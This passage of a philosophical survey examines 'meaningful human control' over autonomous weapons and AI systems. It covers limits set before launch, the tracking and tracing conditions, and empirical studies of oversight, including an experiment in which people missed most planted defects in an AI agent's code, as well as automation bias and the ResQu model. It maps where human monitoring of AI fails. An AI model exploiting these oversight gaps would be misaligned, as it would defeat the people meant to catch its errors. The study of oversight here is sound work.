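- **The sensors.** The weapon must know where it is, even if an enemy sends false navigation signals. Otherwise it may stay strictly within the limits of the wrong valley. Its other sensors must not take a farmhouse with a running generator for a vehicle. To assure a hit on a tank, they must also find three vehicles, and the warheads must work. Precluding strikes outside the valley requires less, since a weapon that finds nothing hits nothing.
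- **The boundary.** It has to limit where the explosions do harm, not just where the weapon searches. If the weapon may be 200 meters off in its position, and fragments can kill at 150 meters, it must aim at least 350 meters inside the edge. That leaves 3.3 by 2.3 kilometers, or about 63% of the valley, and any tank outside this smaller area is off limits. The 200 meters must be the largest possible error. If the weapon stays within it only 95% of the time, harm outside the valley is unlikely but not precluded.
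- **The civilians.** The boundary protects only people outside it. To preclude civilian deaths, the commander needs to know that no civilian is in or near any vehicle the weapon might attack, and that none will arrive while it is active. The two bulldozers probably mean that she can't know this.

### When the area changes after launch

The assumption about civilians is the hardest to maintain, because the commander checks the valley before the launch and the weapon attacks later. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues more generally that people find it harder to predict the effects of their decisions when those decisions are further in time and space from the use of force.

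Suppose civilian cars enter the valley at random, once every two hours on average. If the weapon searches for an hour, there is a 39% chance that at least one car arrives during the search. If it searches for ten minutes, the chance is 8%. A shorter search makes an arrival less likely but never rules it out. A roadblock could rule it out, as long as the soldiers there keep the road closed and there is no other way in. The commander would then depend on the soldiers and share control with them in Rescher's sense.

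Wood replies that the precautions should grow with the time and distance between launch and attack, but that distance by itself doesn't destroy control. If it did, anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch would be inherently wrong. He adds that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air.

A bullet is in the air for only about a second, though, so a family is unlikely to drive into its path without the shooter seeing them first. A weapon that searches for an hour is more like a mine, which is a less reassuring comparison. A mine can stay in a road long after the army that planted it has left, and a passing tractor may set it off. Wood's comparison therefore works best for short missions in places where there is good reason to expect no change. Wood himself says that responsible use requires narrow limits on both area and time.

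### When the limits are too wide

A limit that holds perfectly may still permit what people are worried about. Trabucco's drone killed six noncombatants while apparently keeping to the planner's limit, which allowed strikes in remote areas.

If an outcome is described broadly enough, the commander always has control over it. For example, if she sends a weapon to search an entire country, she can still ensure that it attacks nobody in the country next door. Himmelreich does not say how improbable a particular outcome can be and still be part of the probabilistic outcome for which she is responsible. Wood says that control becomes tighter as the limits become narrower, but he does not say when they become too wide.

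One possible test is whether the commander would be prepared to order the worst result that the limits allow. In the valley, the worst result is that the weapon hits both bulldozers and only one tank, which happens in one launch out of 15. If she would never order that, she can tighten the limits until it is impossible, perhaps by waiting until the bulldozers leave. Or she can rely on it being unlikely, but then the limits no longer give her control over it in the strict sense, and she has to defend the launch using the lenient view.

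Wood would probably answer that this asks too much of anyone in war. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing may know that civilians could be inside. He intends to hit only the enemies, and Wood says the grenade is under his control even if it kills a civilian. Wood may be right, but then we can't use "meaningful human control" to decide whether the soldier should have thrown it. People who demanded such control to protect civilians would also need a rule about how much risk is acceptable.

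### Weapons that learn

A weapon that keeps learning in the field might come to target something nobody had in mind. Wood excludes such weapons from his argument, which assumes that humans have ultimate control over the program. McFarland includes them because people wrote the software that does the learning. In the comments on his post, a reader doubted that programmers could anticipate what a machine might learn. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify that anything within those limits was lawful. The reply left open whether each significant new behavior would need a new legal review, or whether lawyers should review the learning process itself.

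Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, holds that learning reduces human control without necessarily removing it. The unpredictability that learning causes may be low if the weapon can't learn during a mission. It also matters less if the weapon carries little explosive, has a short range and operates where civilians left long ago, as in some trench warfare. Miller adds, more hesitantly, that the stakes of the war may affect how much unpredictability is acceptable.

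Miller disagrees with Wood, even though most of these conditions are limits that people set before launch. He thinks weapons that nobody can override should be prohibited, and finds it very hard to see why anyone would design one when they could include an override. He wants humans in control mainly because he thinks machines can't recognize moral considerations as such. How many civilian deaths would be disproportionate depends on what is at stake in a particular battle, and he doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into a rule for a machine to follow. Defenders of weapons off the loop can point out that staying in contact with a weapon has military disadvantages, as Himmelreich mentions, and that an enemy may jam the link anyway. These points explain why an armed force might want such a weapon, but they don't address Miller's worry about judgment.

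Learning affects some limits more than others. A weapon can't learn to fly further than its fuel will take it or to fire more warheads than it carries. A timer on a separate circuit will switch it off regardless of what it has learned. But learning may change what it classifies as a tank, and perhaps how it estimates its position. A commander using a learning weapon can therefore still preclude attacks in a distant city, but will have much less idea of what it will attack nearby.

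### Shared responsibility and directives written in advance

Since no single person sets all the limits, Miller proposes treating responsibility for such weapons as collective, meaning that individuals are jointly responsible for what they do together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew films him, analysts confirm what he is doing, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his or her own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Armed forces can also design jobs so that particular people have a duty to prevent particular failures, and can punish them in proportion to their part. Miller thinks this could close responsibility gaps.

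Shared responsibility doesn't by itself give anyone more power over the weapon, but it fits the valley example quite well. One person writes the code that keeps the weapon inside the boundary, another draws the boundary, and others close the road. None of them can preclude harm to passing drivers alone, but together they might, in which case each has partial control. If the weapon hits a car because somebody opened the road, it is fairly clear who should answer for it. Wood (2024), replying to an article by Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility, sees less need for such theories, because in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for what follows from it.

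Devitt proposes that commanders record their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". It is based on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. A control directive would cover the period in which nobody can reach the weapon. It would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which people may use it, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for later review.

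Commanders would prepare for this in simulations, together with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down the decisions of a very fast system enough to follow each one, and speed up those of an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. In Trabucco's case, a directive could have required the drone in advance to hold its fire until it received an answer.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but there is a great deal of evidence that they don't improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every possibility in enough depth beforehand is very hard. Devitt replies that a machine is easier to plan for than a patient, because people can restrict its functions and it can't change its mind about the agreement. But the battlefield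 can still change, and an enemy may change it on purpose. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard wheels, made to deceive it, as an enemy truck with 95% confidence, and a directive permitting attacks at that confidence level would permit an attack on the decoy.

A commander and a patient also differ in who bears the risk. Devitt considers the objection that the commander isn't deciding about her own body, and answers that the commander risks legal responsibility and lasting moral distress if the weapon does something terrible. Those risks may make her careful, but they don't give the bulldozer drivers, whose lives depend on the directive, any say in it. Somebody other than the commander would therefore have to check that its limits are narrow enough.

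## The view that control is responsiveness to human reasons

On the last of the four views, people have meaningful control over a machine if it would behave differently when they had good reason to want it to, even if nobody is operating it at the time. Suppose a commander keeps a weapon inside a valley by setting limits before launch, and a bulldozer driver in the valley waves a white flag. The limits don't help the driver, and on this view control depends on whether the weapon would hold its fire in response to the flag.

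Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave this view its standard form. They don't think causal power is enough for meaningful control. An operator may be able to change some parts of a process but not the parts that matter most morally. She may also have too little information to use her power well, or misjudge what the machine can do.

### Guidance control

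This view starts from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people must have *guidance control* over their actions to be responsible for them. Guidance control has two conditions.

One condition for control is that the process that leads a person to act, her "mechanism", must be moderately responsive to reasons. If she had strong reasons to act otherwise, it would lead her to recognize and act on them in a broad enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail this test. He might see a person in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, and accept that he ought to, but be unable to make himself go out.

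The other condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. A mechanism produced by brainwashing fails this condition, but a person who tosses a coin to settle an important matter can still meet it, because she knows that she has chosen a random method and can't disclaim responsibility for the outcome.

Guidance control doesn't require the power to make things turn out differently. Kuilman explains this with the driving instructor mentioned earlier. A learner who takes a bend properly is guiding the car, even though the instructor could have stepped in. The instructor has *regulative control*, the power to choose between alternatives. If he is always quick enough, the car will take the bend whatever the learner does, so in Rescher's terms she has no control over whether it does. Fischer and Ravizza would still hold her responsible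 for a turn she made herself.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines. They treat the weapon a commander acts through as part of the mechanism that leads from her reasons to the result, so the two conditions apply to the weapon as well as to her.

### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It applies no matter how many devices or layers of software separate people from the effects.

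The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's analysis of knowledge. The mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature because it would stand higher if the room were warmer. A sensor tracks whether there are children at a target if it would report children who were there and wouldn't report any if there were none. To be under meaningful human control, a weapon must track both such facts and the reasons of the people behind it. If either changed in a way that mattered morally, the weapon's behavior would have to change too.

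A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Suppose that 90% of the wolves stand in snow and 90% of the huskies on grass. Then the software is right about 90% of the photographs, but it mistakes every husky in the snow for a wolf.

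Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

One person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups understand everything they should, but no single person meets both requirements, so a responsibility gap remains.

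Tracing also covers what people should have checked earlier. Before a flight, a pilot ought to check, or have somebody check for him, whether the collision avoidance system will let him do what he may have to do. If he neglects this and the system later stops him from avoiding a crash, his responsibility traces back to that neglect. The system's designers must not make it unreasonably hard to check.

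Neither condition guarantees that a system does good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who, for military advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. Yet they also argue that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition partly because they can't follow the reasoning that the law requires. Her weapon can't follow it either. Whether a weapon meets the tracking condition therefore depends heavily on whose reasons count as relevant, which the condition doesn't specify.

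### Controllers who never touch the machine

The relevant reasons can be those of designers, legislators or policymakers, even when the machine doesn't respond to its user's reasons. A self-driving car should obey all the traffic rules and perhaps some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's private interpretation of them. People can also help a system track human reasons by changing its surroundings. A car that can't drive safely around cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane.

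Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, apply the view to streets that automated cars share with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They hold that to control a system is to guide it by one's reasons, which needn't involve acting on it directly. An engineer who wrote a car's software, or a policymaker who regulated it, may therefore be among those who control the car years later. The view also explains why it is wrong to program cars to break speed limits as human drivers do, since the manufacturer's reasons would replace those of the legislature, which has the democratic authority to decide.

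Their main example is a zebra crossing. They rank people in four levels, with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the bottom, then the people in the cars, then the designers, and the road authority at the top. The system should follow the lowest level whose reasons fit with those of all the levels above. Normally that is the pedestrians' level, so the cars stop. If a driver doesn't want to stop, her car takes manual control away from her. If a pedestrian loiters on the crossing to hold up traffic, the people in the car may decide to honk or steer carefully around him, but the car still won't run him over.

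Mecacci and colleagues say that giving pedestrians control in this sense takes none away from anyone else, as long as everyone's interests agree. People can't share Rescher's positive control so easily, because one person's veto removes everyone else's. But people mostly care about control when their interests conflict, and then someone loses it under the zebra crossing rule too.

Tracing causes a further difficulty. Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that the system never responds to the reasons of people who don't understand their role as controllers. A four-year-old on the crossing doesn't understand her role as a controller, but the car would still have to stop for her, presumably because the road authority has a reason to protect children. In that case the system protects the child, but she doesn't control it. The same may be true of many adults who step into the road hoping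 the car will stop.

### Two storm barriers

Two cases show how far this view departs from Rescher's. Suppose two harbor towns each have a storm barrier that software opens and closes.

In one case, the guarded barrier, a town's guard has a switch that always prevents the barrier from closing. She has no idea what the barrier's software measures, and the firm that wrote it left no documents and has gone out of business.

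The other town has a sealed barrier with no switch, and nobody can stop the barrier once a storm begins. It closes when the sea would otherwise flood the houses, but only after any ship in the gap has got clear. The town council chose these priorities, and engineers tested the barrier in thousands of simulated storms. The council and the engineers know how it works and that they will have to answer for what it does.

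On Rescher's definition, the guard has full negative control over whether her barrier closes. Nobody has control over the sealed barrier during a storm, although the council had negative control earlier, when it could have refused to install the barrier. Yet the sealed barrier meets the tracking and tracing conditions, while the guarded barrier fails them because nobody understands it or can show that it responds to anything people care about.

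The disagreement about the guard is smaller than it looks. Like Rescher's navigator at the unfamiliar controls, she can't tell whether using her switch would save a ship or flood a street. She controls whether the barrier closes, but she can't use this power to keep people safe. Rescher could agree that in this sense she doesn't "have control over" the barrier.

Suppose the sealed barrier is about to close while a boat carrying badly injured people is ten minutes from the harbor. The harbor master would gladly accept a few wet cellars to let the boat in, but nobody thought of this case when designing the barrier, so it closes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that the barrier failed to track a relevant reason, and was therefore less under human control than people believed. But the town would learn this only from the failure. With a switch, the harbor master could have kept the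 barrier open for the boat, even though nobody had foreseen the need.

A defender of the sealed barrier can answer that people also use switches for bad reasons. A guard who panics or takes a bribe could leave the town open to the sea. Which barrier is better depends on whether the designers' blind spots or the guard's mistakes would do more harm, and that could well differ between towns.

### Does tracking replace the power to assure an outcome?

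One can find out whether someone has control in Rescher's sense by comparing what would happen after each act available to her. Finding out whether a system tracks reasons involves a different but related comparison, between what the system would do under each set of reasons that people might have.

Suppose the sealed barrier does what the reasons require in all possible circumstances. By installing it, the council made sure that it would do the right thing in every storm. The council thus exercised positive control once, in advance. If the barrier does the right thing in only 99 storms out of 100, the council has made the right response very likely, so in Rescher's terms it has mere influence over what the barrier does in any particular storm.

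Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the weaker standard. They don't exclude probabilistic machine learning systems, and they say that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond. The tracking view therefore also faces the problem of who sets the threshold and where. But it improves on the simplest lenient view by requiring the good result to depend on people's reasons, a requirement that a toothless dog's harmlessness doesn't meet.

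Tracking also seems to rely on somebody's power over the machine when reasons change. Suppose a new council cares more about the fishing fleet and wants the barrier to stay open longer. If nobody can reprogram the barrier, it will go on following the old council's reasons. Almost any machine built to order would count as tracking if the test were only that it would have been different had the old council thought differently. On a stricter reading, the barrier must change when people's reasons change. Then either someone must have the power to alter it, or it must detect what people now have reason to want. If it always detected this and acted accordingly, people could stop it whenever they had a good enough reason, and would lack only the power to stop it for a bad one.

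Nobody knows how to build such a machine with confidence, which may be why engineers who apply the view ask for a power to intervene as well. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate tracking and tracing into four properties that a system should have. One of their examples is software that scores job applicants on video interviews, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice:

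- **A moral operating domain.** People explicitly define the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the software stays within them.
- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software have a similar enough picture of the task, including what "teamwork" or "creativity" means for this job.
- **Ability and authority.** People have enough of both to act on their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for more than she has authority over, or have authority over more than she is able to control.
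- **Explicit links.** One can readily connect whatever the software does with the decisions of people who knew they were responsible.

The requirement of ability and authority includes a reasonable way to overrule the software. An employer who sees the scores only after the selection is over can't influence it, and a manager who merely signs off on recommendations has authority but doesn't use any ability to judge them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to step in because they doubt that anyone can fully specify the moral limits in advance. Probabilistic guarantees may not hold in the real world, and people disagree about morals, so somebody must be able to decide when the system should depart from its limits. The harbor master's argument for a switch is similar.

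### Wood's thermostat

Wood, who defends control through limits set in advance, thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He imagines that he has set his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague who may fall ill if the room is too cold is coming to a meeting. Wood now has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't detect that reason.

In another version, a smart thermostat learns how warm Wood himself feels. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Suppose he can change the setting only early in the morning and forgets to. Wood says the thermostat is still under his meaningful control, and he has simply failed in his duty to his colleague.

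The best reply is probably that the thermostat is only part of the system. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the framework also counts the people and institutions around a device as part of the system. Wood and his thermostat together could have responded to the colleague's illness, since he could have turned up the heat that morning. Fischer and Ravizza's test is also moderate, so the system can pass it despite a single lapse of memory. But this reply makes tracking depend on ordinary control, because the system is responsive only if Wood has the power to set the thermostat.

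His example is also less convincing if the colleague announces his visit at noon. Wood could presumably still say that he controlled the thermostat when he set it. Most people would add that he no longer controls the temperature, which is what matters to the colleague.

Wood's second objection is that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons or adapt to new moral information, because people make the decisions and weapons only execute processes. This seems right for a rifle, whose user can stop shooting when an enemy surrenders. But if nobody can call a weapon off, the surrender makes no difference unless the weapon itself responds to it. The surrendering soldier therefore has good reason to want the weapon to respond, even if the law does not require it.

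### When reasons allow more than one answer

Kozlovski argues that even if a system could find all the relevant reasons and weigh them correctly, those reasons would often fail to single out one right action. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinetist. Neither career may be better than the other, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't.

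Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should follow, and finds that none of them solves this problem:

- **Only good reasons.** Herman Veluwenkamp proposes that systems track the reasons people really have for acting, not whatever happens to motivate them. But good reasons can support both careers. The proposal might also make a car refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund, and it isn't clear that a car should refuse.
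- **A moral operating domain.** Designers could tell the car to ignore a passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. This takes care of the gambler, but the reasons that remain can still conflict without a winner.
- **A proximity scale.** Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how directly they bear on behavior. A driver's wish to steer is close to the behavior, while society's interest in safety is more distant. In their example, Lucy's car lets her steer until she fails to brake for an obstacle, and then takes over, because a close reason may not override a more distant one. Kozlovski objects that giving each reason a value assumes a common unit of measurement, which may not exist.

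He asks the reader to imagine software that calculates the best response to a mutiny over unpaid wages. An officer might negotiate or punish, depending on how she weighs justice, deterrence and reconciliation. Assigning a number to each consideration and adding up the numbers would not make the answer more correct.

A defender of tracking might answer that a system needs only to avoid acting against the balance of reasons. If two patients have equally defensible claims to a donated organ, the software may recommend either. Kozlovski grants something like this about blame, since it may be enough that nobody relied on bad reasons. But this weaker requirement doesn't help the doctor who has to explain why patient A got the organ and patient B did not. Citing A's age or number of children doesn't explain the choice if other facts support B's claim equally well.

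On Rescher's account, a person can have control even when reasons don't settle the choice. A doctor who can assign the organ to either patient decides which of them gets it, even if she could defend both choices. If the software decides, it may respond perfectly to human reasons without any human having determined who lives. Anyone who thinks that a person should make such choices must therefore require more than tracking. Kozlovski suggests, among other things, that software detect these cases and refer them to people. That would leave the choice to a person, but if such cases are as common as he believes, the software might refer much of its work back to people.

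### Which reasons are relevant, and who answers for them

Designers may not even know which reasons to include. *How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2024) illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot is still proving irrelevant facts, such as that pulling the wagon won't change the color of the walls.

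Learning from data doesn't remove the difficulty, because designers still choose the data, the goal and the kind of pattern the system can find. The world also changes after they make these choices. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of navigation software that sent drivers towards California wildfires. Designers also rely on the people they consult to decide what is relevant. A recommendation system designed with adults in mind may serve children badly if nobody consulted parents.

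The proposed remedy is *contestation*. People affected by a system should be able to object to what it does throughout its life, and their objections should lead designers to change its data, its goal or the patterns it looks for. This could work well for recommendations or loan decisions, where mistakes can often be reversed. It comes too late for the people in a vehicle that a drone has struck, although it might protect others in the future. Contestation also makes the system responsive by giving people some power over it, and how much depends on whether designers must act on an objection or only consider it.

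Kuilman's dissertation raises a similar problem about tracing by asking whether Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, is responsible for crimes that users plan there. A designer may contribute to a harm without knowing what he is making possible, so it isn't enough that Durov's earlier actions helped to cause the crimes. We could also require that he knew, or ought to have known, about them, but it is hard to say how much foresight is enough, since nobody can foresee every use of a design. Users may be no better placed than designers, because someone who relies on a search system can't judge the documents it never showed her.

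Fischer and Ravizza offer another solution. Children learn to see themselves as responsible because adults treat them that way, and designers could learn this too. Kuilman doubts that this is enough, since training can't prepare people for dangers nobody has thought of. He concludes that tracing needs *normative* conditions, which determine who ought to answer for a harm. He suggests that those who profit from a technology's influence on its users are most responsible for it.

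Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept part of this, because they require only that someone be in a position to understand the system, so a designer who never tried to understand it has no excuse. But if Kuilman is right, a company might have to answer for a harm that it could neither foresee nor prevent. That may be fair and may make companies more careful, but tracing a harm to such a company would no longer show that anybody had control.

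## Whether a person who can intervene really determines the result

Engineers who apply the tracking view still want someone to be able to overrule the machine, and the strict view requires little else. Both approaches assume that a person who can stop a harm will normally do so, which is an empirical claim.

To prevent a harm, a person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to act before it is too late, and have a stop mechanism that works. Suppose she notices 80% of dangerous cases, decides in time in 70% of the cases she notices, and has a stop mechanism that works 99% of the time. She then prevents 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99, or about 55%, of the harms. In Rescher's terms, she only influences whether the harm happens, even though the stop mechanism almost always works.

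These figures are invented, but the steps are close to those in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI. In that framework, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Detectability should be a separate condition because even an attentive operator can't find an error that leaves no trace in what she sees.

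Even a stop that works may come too late to help much. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where people could take over from an AI agent. They helped much less when the system called them in because a customer was already upset than when it did so because of a technical problem.

### An experiment with flawed code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied where oversight breaks down. They had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read, test and edit the code themselves. If they noticed the defect, only a lack of skill could stop them from fixing it. They fixed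 it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| They did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
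| They checked something relevant to the task | 40 |
| They produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| They fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. They did extra checking in all but six cases, so laziness doesn't explain these results. The largest loss came from checking the wrong things, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases they had the evidence but misread it.

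In 34 of the 43 cases where the overseers left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer who relied on them to report their doubts would have heard about few of these mistakes.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one flawless task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, people supervising a machine that works well for months at a time may be likely to miss its hidden defects.

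The 39% figure is specific to this experiment. The researchers planted the defects, and the proportion that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. But the experiment shows that people can have full power to correct a machine, actively use that power, and still let most of the machine's mistakes through.

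### Automation bias

Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in 1983, long before coding agents, as an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to today's AI.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine *automation bias*. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which she follows its bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The supervisor of a better machine may therefore catch a smaller share of its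 mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisor catches 55. An improved version makes only 20, but she has come to trust it and catches just four. Harms fall from 45 to 16, so the improvement is well worth having. But her contribution has nearly disappeared, so it is a mistake to cite her presence as the reason the machine is safe.

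The bias persists with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favorably. Inconvenience can therefore make people less likely to use a veto they still have.

### How much does the person add?

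Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure a person's share in an outcome. They use *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The *conditional* entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains when one knows Y.

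Let Y be the machine's verdict on an object, such as "target" or "not a target", and let X be the person's decision to attack it or not. Her share in the outcome is then

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. If one can always predict her decision from the machine's verdict, her share is 0. If the verdict is no help at all in predicting it, her share is 1, or 100%.

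One can work through the formula with a case from the later experiments. A worker inspects items of which 40% are defective. By eye alone she would judge 69% of them correctly. A machine that judges about 87% correctly shows her a red or green light, and she makes the final decision. If she combines the two sources of information as well as possible, she goes along with the machine nearly every time:

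| Machine's verdict | How often it occurs | How often she rejects the item | Remaining uncertainty about her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 42.5% | 98.1% | 0.136 bits |
| green | 57.5% | 1.3% | 0.100 bits |

When the machine's verdict is known, the average remaining uncertainty about her decision is 0.425 × 0.136 + 0.575 × 0.100, or about 0.115 bits. Without the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.983 bits, because she rejects about 42% of all items. Her share is therefore 0.115/0.983, or 12%, even though no item gets through without her consent.

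In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon system, the person also makes the final decision. She can call off any attack and can order one that the machine advised against, so she has both positive and negative control, on Rescher's definitions, over whether the weapon attacks. But Douer and Meyer calculate that her share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other things, as measured on a standard scale of sensitivity.

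These results assume that she and the weapon's designers want the same things. If she thinks it far worse to hit a civilian than they did, she has reason to discount the machine's advice even though its sensors are better than her eyes. Her share can then rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50% with a machine three times as sensitive as she is.

### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The model describes an ideally rational person. To find out what real people do, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave 60 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality control task in which they judged whether rectangles of varying height came from a shorter group (intact items) or a taller one (defective items). The two groups overlapped heavily for half the students, which made these students poor judges, and only slightly for the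 other half. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate machine and 100 with a less accurate one, and the second 50 in each set counted towards their score.

| Student's own judgment | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | 69% | 77% |
| poor | good | 12% | 46% |
| good | poor | 87% | 85% |
| good | good | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were roughly right except when students who were poor judges worked with a good machine. These students should have followed the machine almost always, but they overrated their own ability. With the machine they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

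This is the opposite of automation bias, and it complicates the usual advice to keep people more involved. The students' share was nearly four times as large as it should have been, which made the results worse. People may defer to a machine too much in one task and too little in another, so one can't know without testing whether a particular supervisor needs more or less self-confidence.

A larger share is also not the same as more control in Rescher's sense. An operator who ignores the machine and makes each decision by tossing a coin has a share of 100%, though she has no idea which of her decisions are right. Douer and Meyer also find that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have exactly the same share, because their model doesn't consider how long each has to decide, which was the whole difficulty for Trabucco's drone operator.

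The 2018 measure is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't measure how much a person contributed to one particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for a single past event.

### Power that nobody would sensibly use

A case from an Israeli cheese factory shows how a person's share in determining a result can differ from her power to intervene. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an alarm that signals when a milk tank is empty, so that the operator can press a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alarm for a full tank, and if the operator trusts the alarm and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

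The operator can always check the tank by leaving the control room for 15 minutes and climbing a ladder. But 99.975% of the alarms are correct, and even when the operator suspects that the tank is still full, the chance that it is empty after an alarm is about 99.8%. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels on average and a wrongly flushed tank costs 5,040, so the cheapest policy is to believe every alarm. If the operator follows that policy, one can predict everything the operator does from the alarms, so the operator's share in determining the result is zero.

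On Rescher's account, however, the operator has negative control over the loss of any particular tank of milk, because inspecting the tank first would definitely prevent the loss. The operator has good reason not to use this power, and nobody could use it every time. The 30 tanks produce about 144 alarms a day, and inspecting a tank for every alarm would take 36 hours.

So a share of zero may mean only that following the machine was sensible, not that the person was powerless. If the alarm guarded against a death instead of spoiled milk, an inspection might be worth doing, and the same power to intervene would then affect the result.

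Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory about a case in which an operator had believed a false alarm and ruined a tank of milk. The control room operator they asked thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the operator in the case fully responsible, because that operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. Five people are too few to generalize from, but their disagreement makes sense, because the managers were thinking of what could have been done about one tank, while the control room operator was thinking of what anyone could do with alarms coming in all day.

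### Drivers and air defense crews

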